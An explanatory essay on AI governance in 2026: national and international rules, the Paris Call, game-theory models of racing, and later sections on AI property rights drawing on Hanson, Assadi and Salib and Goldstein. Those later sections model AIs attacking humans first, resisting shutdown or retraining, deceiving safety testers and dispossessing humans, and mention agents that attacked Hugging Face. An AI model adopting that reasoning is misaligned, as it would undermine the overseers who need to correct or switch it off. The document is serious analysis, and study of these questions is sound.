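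Chinese leaders talk more about losing control of AI. In 2026 Xi Jinping called for AI to be "always under human control", with more laws, monitoring and emergency systems. Gulf News' *Trump at UN opposes global AI rules, calls them ‘globalist scheme’* reports that in July he also said no single country should dominate AI, a position that suits China because it is trying to catch up. The Chinese outlet ifeng reported that on 3 November China's economic planning agency promised faster AI legislation and safety standards covering the whole life of a system. An essay that month in *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, warned that the most advanced models already showed signs of escaping human constraints, and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival.

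The essay is good evidence that the party takes the danger seriously, but it isn't binding. None of the three Chinese developers that the Future of Life Institute graded in 2026 had published a safety framework.

Britain wants an agreement among the G20, a group of large economies that it will chair in 2027. Burnham calls the proposal the Manchester Compact. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* sets out its four aims:

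- People can tell when an AI system is going wrong and can step in.
- Developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
- AI serves the public and stays out of the hands of people who would misuse it.

Britain's AI Security Institute plans to publish draft technical standards before the G20 meets in Miami in December 2026. G20 leaders would approve the compact in Manchester on 27 and 28 November 2027. Burnham has admitted that the world can't wait that long to act, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. The G20 works by consensus, so Trump or Xi could block or weaken the compact. Burnham has also indicated that international principles should come before a British AI law, *Business Quarter* reported, so British companies may face no new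 duties until other countries agree.

The EU already has binding rules in its AI Act, but has postponed some of them. The Act puts extra duties on "high-risk" systems, such as those that help decide who gets a job or a loan. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, delayed these duties from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to the National Law Review. For AI built into regulated products such as medical devices, the start moved from August 2027 to 2 August 2028. The amendment also bans AI-generated child sexual abuse material and apps that make fake nude pictures of real people, starting on 2 December 2026.

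Banning such apps costs Europe's serious AI companies almost nothing, but complying with the postponed duties is expensive. Chatham House attributes the EU's turn towards "competitiveness" to pressure from industry, fear of an American backlash and concern about growth. The technical standards companies needed to comply were also late, so some delay was reasonable. The amendment did not postpone the duties on developers of general-purpose models, which matter more for the danger of losing control of AI.

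### The Paris appeal

On 9 November 2026 the governments of Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, an appeal organised by the French president, Emmanuel Macron. Ten companies also signed, according to the Canadian government's list in Haber's *Yapay zeka güvenliği için ülkeler ve teknoloji devleri güçlerini birleştirdi* (2026): Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI, Sakana AI and Synthesia. So did four research and campaign groups, LawZero, SaferAI, AI Safety Connect and Ifri.

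The companies promised to disclose their models' capabilities and risks, to allow some independent testing, and to be able to shut their systems down when something goes wrong. The tests should cover deliberate misuse and loss of control. Results that are safe to publish would go into a public directory, in a standard format that lets readers compare models. The signatories also agreed to develop early warnings of serious incidents.

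The French announcement included no timetable or sanctions, according to Libnanews (2026). Florian Martin-Bariteau, a law professor in Ottawa, told Global News (*Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?*) that he had nothing against the text but it would never work without regulators to follow it up.

The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign the declaration, as BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* reports. Most of the six governments have no frontier developer of their own to restrain, so they gave up little by signing. This fits a pattern described three years earlier in Just Security's *The Tragedy of AI Governance*, in which the actors with the most power to regulate AI have the least interest in doing so, and those with the most interest have the least power. The signatures of Anthropic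 and OpenAI are more significant, because both companies build leading models and their own government opposes international controls.

A statement by 20 countries in September was more ambitious, but it only asked United Nations members to explore the idea of a new institution. This institution could set standards, make verification possible and convene states when AI passes certain levels of ability (Karadeglija, 2026, *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI*). Neither the United States nor China supported the request.

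### What kind of problem each rule poses

Some AI rules mainly require governments to settle on terms. In September the United States and China agreed to create a channel for communicating about AI incidents. If runaway agents broke into American power companies, both countries would want to establish quickly that the Chinese army had not sent them. But according to InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026), the White House did not say when the channel would start, which incidents would justify using it, or what each side would tell the other. Even once the channel exists, each government could be tempted to hide its own embarrassing accidents.

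Common tests for AI models raise a similar dispute. Developers would rather pass one test than a different one in every country, but each government may prefer its own. Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, said after the Paris meeting that states could take different approaches to monitoring models. Agreeing on a test would also leave the pass mark to be settled. A government may be tempted to free-ride by setting a low pass mark to attract developers while other countries bear part of the risk.

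Keeping weapons knowledge from terrorists is closer to an assurance problem. If one country lets a developer publish a model that explains how to make a dangerous virus, terrorists anywhere can download it, and other countries' safeguards become much less useful. Each government therefore has good reason to impose safeguards if it expects the others to do so. But a ban on publishing the most dangerous models would hurt China's open-weight developers more than American companies that sell access.

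Cyberattacks give governments a stronger reason to cheat. All of them want criminals and runaway agents kept out of hospitals and power stations, but many also break into other countries' networks. A government that finds a flaw in widely used software can report it, which protects everyone, including its rivals, or keep it secret for its own spies. Each government does best if it keeps its findings secret while the others report theirs, as in a prisoner's dilemma. Allies that don't expect to attack each other can cooperate more easily. In September, Burnham announced a partnership with the United States to protect critical infrastructure, according to ABC Color's *Burnham anuncia una alianza de IA con EEUU para proteger "infraestructuras críticas"* (2026).

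The EU's high-risk duties cover uses such as AI in hiring. A rule on AI in hiring mostly protects people in the country that adopts it, so Europe benefits even if no other government follows. Governments hesitate to adopt such rules because they fear that investment will move elsewhere.

### Does restraint hand the lead to a rival?

The main argument against limiting the speed of AI development is that a country that holds back lets its rival win. Clayton says "The risk of not being first is high", because falling behind exposes the country to more danger from its adversaries (The News International, *Trump's Super Intelligence Force*). The counterargument is that an AI system nobody controls would threaten the country that built it as well as its rivals, so there is little point in being first to build one.

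An invented example shows when each argument holds. Two rival states can each either keep to a common limit or race. A state that races alone gains a lead worth *L*, and the other loses the same amount. If at least one races, there is a chance *p* of a disaster that harms each state by *X*. Let *L* be 10 and *X* be 100.

| What happens | Result for a state if *p* is 5% | Result if *p* is 20% |
|---|---|---|
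| Both hold back | 0 | 0 |
| It races alone | 5 | −10 |
| Both race | −5 | −20 |
| It holds back alone | −15 | −30 |

If the risk of disaster is 5%, this is a prisoner's dilemma, so both states race and each ends up with −5. At 20%, it becomes an assurance problem. A state no longer wants to race alone, because the disaster threatens it too, but it would still race if it expected its rival to, since −20 is better than −30.

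The change comes when *pX* is greater than *L*, which here means a risk above 10%. Beyond that point, holding back pays if the state thinks its rival will also hold back with a probability greater than

*L*/(*pX*).

Governments need a trust level of 50% if the risk is 20%, and 25% if the risk is 40%. Stronger evidence of danger therefore reduces the trust they need, and inspections can provide some of it.

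Both governments have to believe the evidence, though. If one puts the risk at 5% and the other at 20%, the first will race, and the second will race because it expects the first to. Trump has compared warnings about AI to warnings about climate change, which he also dismisses, while *Qiushi* has published a warning about human survival. Britain's AI Security Institute could help narrow the gap between their views. It told Burnham that AI might advance faster than people's ability to control it, but that this was "highly uncertain". That uncertainty is an obstacle too, as it was in Barrett and Dannenberg's experiments.

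The example also assumes that both states' systems are equally dangerous. A government that trusts its own developers and fears its rival's may think racing reduces the risk of disaster, so it would treat a high risk as a reason to go faster. This is probably the hardest disagreement to resolve, because each government can believe that the other's developers are the more dangerous ones.

The risk of losing the lead in AI is a much stronger argument against a long pause by one country than against most of the rules governments are discussing. Trump said in September that the United States led China by at least a year, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. If he is right, the country could spend three months on extra safety tests and still be at least nine months ahead. Reporting incidents takes hardly any time, and protecting model weights from theft helps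 a leading country stay ahead.

The United States is instead trying to slow China. On 16 November, three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, the Commerce Department restricted remote access to advanced chips through data centres in five countries. China's foreign and commerce ministries objected, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). A longer lead would give American developers more time for safety work, if they used it that way, but such measures make it harder to build the trust that an agreement to hold back would need.

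### Governments that promote, buy and fight with AI

Unlike nuclear regulators under the Convention on Nuclear Safety, the officials who oversee AI often promote it too. Trump's task force has to advise him on the risks of AI and also make sure that the United States continues to lead. One of its leaders, Emil Michael, is in charge of technology at the Pentagon. The American institute for AI standards receives about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to the Associated Press's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026).

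Governments that favour international rules have similar conflicts. Shortly before Canada signed the Paris appeal, it announced a $1.6 billion investment in Cohere, which signed too. Punishing Cohere for breaking its promises would reduce the value of the government's own investment. Chatham House notes that France and Germany had earlier lobbied to weaken the AI Act's requirements for the most general models. In February 2025, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* announced both the present name of Britain's AI Security Institute and an agreement with Anthropic to help the economy grow. A government that wants a company's investment has less reason to criticise its models, though the agreement doesn't prove that the institute is lenient.

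Countries that rely on foreign models would also find it hard to punish the companies that make them. A port that detains one tanker can still unload others, but a country that barred the leading American models would deprive its own businesses and hospitals of tools they use, and might have only weaker ones to replace them.

The United States has much more leverage, because it can decide who gets advanced chips. On 15 November it signed a declaration with nine partner countries, including India, on protecting sensitive technology and supply chains, according to Hindustan Times' *AI almost completely good, but won't allow it to be stifled*. It could make access to chips depend on safety tests, as a club limits its benefits to members who follow its rules, but so far it has used its control mainly to keep chips from its rivals.

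Governments also exempt their armed forces. The AI Act does not apply to systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes. The AI Action Summit's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), from an earlier summit in Paris, covered only civil uses, as previous summits had. When Macron and Takaichi discussed AI safety in April 2026, they also recognised that military AI could bring benefits such as greater precision, according to Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2026).

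Exempting military AI is partly justified. Armies can't publish how their weapons work, separate laws already govern warfare, and many states would refuse to sign an agreement that covered military AI. But an army in combat has strong reasons to let AI act quickly and with little supervision, and a military agent that escaped would be as dangerous as a civilian one. An exemption also lets a government move a project that the rules forbid into a defence laboratory.

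Trump and Xi may have agreed on one limit on AI. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, as saying after the Shenzhen meeting that AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions". Chinese state media reported more generally that Xi called for keeping AI under human control. Without a common text, each government can decide for itself which actions are "major".

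### What outsiders could check now

Governments could already check some promises about AI without trusting one another much. For others, they would see only the less important half.

| Promise | What outsiders could check now | What they could not |
|---|---|---|
| Keep an incident channel open | Whether the other side answers | Whether it reports its own accidents |
| Publish safety tests | Whether the results appear on time | Whether the tests covered secret models |
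| Refuse to help terrorists | How a released model answers test requests | What altered private copies do |
| Limit computing power | Where the largest data centres are | What their chips are computing |
| Slow down development | When companies release models | How good their unreleased models are |
| Keep humans in military decisions | What official policy requires | What weapons do in combat |

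The third promise is the best place to start because a foreign institute can test a released model directly, much as scientists measured banned chemicals in the air. If the weights are public, the institute doesn't need the developer's secrets or anyone's permission.

Checking the pace of development would require inspectors inside the companies. Chatham House thinks China can't accept outside access to confidential model weights and training. Trump is also reluctant to share with a rival. "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other," he told reporters in September.

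Chips are easier to inspect than software because they are physical objects, according to Just Security. But counting the chips in each country would not be enough, since a Chinese company can train a model on computers in Malaysia. Inspectors would also have to know who was renting the machines, which is why the American rule of 16 November covers remote access.

Human control of weapons is even harder to verify. A drone that waits for a soldier's approval can look identical to one that doesn't, and a software update can remove the approval step after an inspection.

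## Whether AI systems would keep to rules they depend on themselves

The rules for AI that governments and companies have discussed bind the people who build and use it. Some economists, lawyers and philosophers have asked whether AI systems could have their own stake in human institutions, and keep to the rules for that reason. They mean systems that pursue long-term goals, some of which conflict with what people want. The argument depends only on how these systems behave, so they need not be conscious.

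The economist Robin Hanson made an early version of this argument in a 2009 blog post, *Prefer Law To Values*. He thought it mattered more for robots and humans to share good law than for robots to have the right values, which most experts at a workshop he had attended considered very important. He argued that someone who had to emigrate would care less about the locals' opinions than about whether they would trade with him and leave his property alone. In his view, humans could live beside far more capable robots much as pensioners live in a foreign country, with few skills to sell but savings that the law protects.

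Shared interest in law could lead AI systems to respect humans' rights if AIs need law to settle disputes among themselves and the same law covers humans. It also helps if robbing humans would weaken the protection AIs rely on. Guive Assadi's *The case for AI property rights* develops this point. If a group of AIs robbed humans, each AI would have to wonder whether the others would rob it next. Assadi compares this with Alaska, where property not owned by the federal government is worth about $1 trillion. The other 49 states could change the constitution and take it all. He thinks they hold back partly because they care about Alaskans, but mainly because nobody would trust property rights afterwards. It is hard to tell how much each reason matters, and AIs might share only the concern about property rights.

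### Why each side might attack first

*AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, *Virginia Law Review*, 2026) starts from current law, under which an AI system is its owner's property. A company gains by replacing a system that shares 40% of the company's goals with one that shares 80%. A system that can foresee this has reason to resist, and the police and courts would side with the owner.

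Their model has two players, humans and AIs, and each can attack the other or leave it alone. A human attack includes shutting an AI down or retraining it to have different goals. An AI attack is anything that permanently stops humans from pursuing their goals. Each cell lists the humans' payoff first, then the AIs'.

| One-shot conflict | AIs attack | AIs leave humans alone |
|---|---|---|
| **Humans attack** | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
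| **Humans leave AIs alone** | 0, 5,000 | 3,000, 3,000 |

Fighting destroys resources, most of all when both sides attack, but a side that attacks a peaceful opponent takes everything that survives. Attacking is better whatever the other side does. An attacker gets 5,000 instead of 3,000 if the other side stays peaceful, and 1,000 instead of 0 if the other side attacks. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and both sides end up with 1,000.

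Threatening AIs with punishment would not help, because it cannot make things worse for a system that already expects its owner to shut it down. A right not to be deleted is also unreliable. If this right shifts part of the 5,000 from humans to AIs that obey them, the AIs must receive more than 1,000 or they will attack, and humans must keep more than 3,000 or they would do better to leave the AIs alone. Both conditions can be met when a successful attack is worth 5,000, but not when it is worth only 3,999. The AIs would also know that humans would be tempted to withdraw a right that brought them no benefit.

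### Turning one fight into many trades

Salib and Goldstein would give AIs the rights to make contracts, own property and sue those who harm them, as companies already can. A court can enforce a contract in which an AI designs a vaccine in return for computing time. But a contract between humans and AIs not to destroy each other would be worthless, because no court would be left to enforce it.

In the model, each trade is worth 3 to each side, and the sides can trade again the next day. An attack ends the trading forever. After 1,667 trades, each side has gained 5,001, slightly more than it could have won by attacking.

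Peace still isn't guaranteed, because a side that expects an attack does better to attack too. The prisoner's dilemma has become an assurance problem. If *T* is the total value of future trade to each side, and *p* is the chance that the other side will trade peacefully, trading pays when

*pT* > 5,000*p* + 1,000(1 − *p*), or *p* > 1,000/(*T* − 4,000).

| Exchanges expected | Value of trade to each side | Trust needed |
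|---|---|---|
| 1,667 | 5,001 | 99.9% |
| 2,000 | 6,000 | 50% |
| 4,000 | 12,000 | 12.5% |

When trade is only slightly more valuable than conquest, each side still has to be almost certain that the other will cooperate. Salib and Goldstein suggest building trust by granting AIs the rights early, while humans could still force them to work for nothing. Giving up that advantage would be good evidence that humans meant to cooperate.

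The model also treats later gains as worth as much as immediate ones, though they may be worth less. Salib and Goldstein think that allowing for this would generally just increase the number of exchanges needed. But if each exchange is worth 0.1% less than the one before, even an endless series is worth only 3,000, so attacking is better. The effect is the same if trade has a 0.1% chance of ending after each exchange. An AI that expects a newer model to replace it soon would therefore have much less reason to keep the peace.

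In episode 44 of his podcast AXRP, Daniel Filan asked Salib what happens if both sides can foresee the end of trade. Salib agreed that they would fight immediately, since neither would want to wait for the other to strike. But he pointed out that countries usually behave as if trade can continue indefinitely. The United States could easily seize Guatemala's natural resources, for example, but it buys Guatemalan coffee instead.

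The evidence so far is theoretical and historical. Salib and Goldstein cite research showing that Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims have long traded have less religious violence today. In an experiment, Israelis who received Israeli and Palestinian shares to trade became more likely to vote for peace. These findings make it plausible that trade discourages violence, but they concern people, who share many needs and can't copy themselves. Nobody has yet observed how an AI with its own property and long-term goals behaves.

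### What humans would have left to sell

Trade can continue even if AIs become better than humans at every job. Salib and Goldstein imagine a tax lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour and could do her own tax return in half an hour. An accountant needs an hour but charges $300. The lawyer should hire the accountant, because doing it herself would cost her $500 in fees. Similarly, an AI short of computer chips might pay humans to maintain its servers so that it could use the chips for something more valuable.

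Whether an AI would keep to such rules depends on what it is short of. Humans need energy to live, but not advanced chips. An AI short of energy might prefer to take the world's power supply and do the maintenance itself. Filan raised the further problems that the AI might offer wages too low to live on or find it too much trouble to explain the work. Salib accepted that both could happen.

*Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) argues that a patient AI, even if it were greedy and stronger than humans, would have to pay in advance for goods it could otherwise steal. This gives such an AI a good reason not to rob people who still produce something useful, but it does little to protect people who don't.

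Assadi argues that AIs would respect the property even of people who did no work, because robbing them would make every other owner nervous. His argument therefore fits Hanson's pensioners better, but it depends heavily on AIs seeing a threat to humans as a threat to themselves.

### A law that leaves humans out

AIs could instead agree to respect one another's property and take everyone else's. American courts protected property and enforced contracts among white citizens for generations while treating enslaved people as property. Slaveholders had little reason to fear that they would be enslaved next, because the law drew a clear line between the two groups. The line between humans and AIs could be just as clear.

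Assadi replies that conquerors have often taken less than they could. For example, some Indian royal houses kept their lands until 1948, after the British had left. He also argues that the American government harmed itself when it decided in the 1830s to drive the Cherokees and other tribes from their land, because tribes elsewhere stopped trusting its promises and the wars with them became more costly. But the broken promises alarmed other tribes, who had reason to think they might be next, far more than they alarmed settlers, who went on trusting their own property rights.

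A case that Salib and Goldstein mention supports Assadi better. When the Portuguese Inquisition seized the wealth of merchants with Jewish ancestry, it also stopped foreigners from collecting debts those merchants owed them, and foreigners became reluctant to trade with Portugal. The Inquisition continued anyway, because the church gained from the seizures and the king could do little to stop it. So people who profit from robbing one group can keep doing it even when it harms the whole economy.

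Assadi concedes that the British colonists in Tasmania may have gained by taking everything from the native people, who had no authorities to negotiate with. He thinks AIs are more likely to rob humans if a powerful society of AIs appears suddenly, and less likely if many kinds of AI gradually join organisations that also include people. He compares the second case to an ice-cream seller and Amazon, which are subject to the same law although Amazon is far better organised. He also warns that denying AIs any rights would give them a common cause against humans.

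AIs might not need law among themselves. Salib and Goldstein note that millions of copies of one system would in effect be a single actor if they had the same goals and could coordinate. The agents that attacked Hugging Face, most of them copies of one model, worked together, but the episode was brief and is not evidence of lasting common goals. Assadi expects coordination problems to remain, because AIs may hide information from one another or break agreements.

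AI systems could also dispossess humans legally. If they could vote, they could tax land or energy so heavily that people without an income lost everything. Salib and Goldstein leave open whether AIs should have political rights. They observe that governments rarely tax foreign companies out of existence, because governments gain from doing business with those companies. But that incentive would not protect humans who had nothing left to sell.

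### An AI that could win

An AI that can defeat humanity while losing almost nothing does not need the courts. Salib and Goldstein accept this, and say that if the first candidates for rights are that strong, "We are dead either way." But they think an AI would have to be extremely powerful to do this, because it would need to win with hardly any risk and before humans could destroy the things it wanted. They suggest that humans could prepare a way to cripple the production of advanced chips if AIs attacked.

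They use an example to show how the losses from war affect bargaining. If a war would destroy 20% of all resources and each side had an even chance of winning, each could expect 40% from fighting, so both would prefer a deal that gave them more than that. If the AIs' chance of winning were 95% instead, they could expect 76% from fighting, and humans 4%. A peaceful deal would still be possible, but it might leave humans with barely more than 4%. Because war destroys resources, strong AIs have a reason to bargain, but not necessarily to respect what humans already own.

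Assadi also accepts that his argument fails if one AI quickly surpasses everyone else, since it would have no other AIs to fear. He put the chance of a runaway improvement in AI software at 5–10%, partly because chip supply could not grow fast enough to support one. This estimate may be too low, since he last edited his post in January 2026 and by September Amodei was warning that AI had begun to speed up its own development.

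Rights could also help a moderately strong AI become unbeatable, because it could earn money and spend it on chips or weapons. Salib and Goldstein reply that without rights a war would come anyway, and sooner. This follows from their model, which assumes that humans can't control such an AI for long. But if developers could keep it under control while they corrected its goals, giving it money and legal protection might add to the danger.

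### Trading honestly and accepting shutdown

An AI that never steals and always pays its debts could still refuse to let inspectors examine it or let people switch it off. Salib and Goldstein therefore add separate safety rules. They would forbid AIs from improving their own abilities without human oversight or from buying weapons and political influence, and might require them to report how they use computing power. They would not give AIs a broad right to privacy, or rights to copy or improve themselves. Penalties would depend on how much a breach helped an AI gain power, because the breach might do no harm until much later.

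Property would give AIs a reason to obey some of these rules. Salib told Filan that Jeff Bezos puts up with many laws he presumably dislikes because access to markets is worth more to him than running away with Amazon's money. Suppose future trade is worth 10,000 to an AI, and secretly improving itself would bring it 2,000. If inspectors have a 30% chance of catching it, and it would then lose all its future trade, it would lose 3,000 on average to gain 2,000, so it does better to comply.

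An order to shut down permanently is different, because the AI would lose the whole 10,000 by obeying. Even a 10% chance of escaping is worth 1,000 to it, and if it tries and fails, it is no worse off than if it had obeyed. The more an AI gains from the legal system, the more it would lose in a shutdown, so the stake that makes fines effective also gives it a stronger reason to resist being shut down.

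This also affects inspections. Salib thinks monitoring is compatible with AI rights if its purpose is to catch lawbreaking, but not if a company uses it to make an AI do only what the company wants. He warns that a safety test is dangerous if failing it means shutdown or retraining, because the AI then has a reason to deceive the testers. Yet shutdown and retraining are the measures a developer would most want to take if a test found a serious problem.

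*Against Coercion* (2026) would go further and give AIs inalienable ownership of their weights and the computing power they need to exist, which would make a dangerous one even harder to stop. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (2025) points out that people can switch an AI off temporarily without permanent harm, so its rights may not conflict with safety. An AI that trusted people to restart it would lose little by obeying. *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (2026) proposes weighing AI rights against other rights and using due process, which could reassure an AI that nobody would shut it down arbitrarily. But a dangerous AI would gain the least from a fair hearing, because it could expect to lose.

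Assadi thinks property rights would encourage companies to build better-behaved AIs, since developers could recover their training costs only from systems willing to hand over part of their wages. But a system that willingly pays its developer can still refuse to let anyone switch it off. Developers would have to train it to accept permanent shutdown even when it had a lot to lose, so its values would still matter a great deal, however good the law was.
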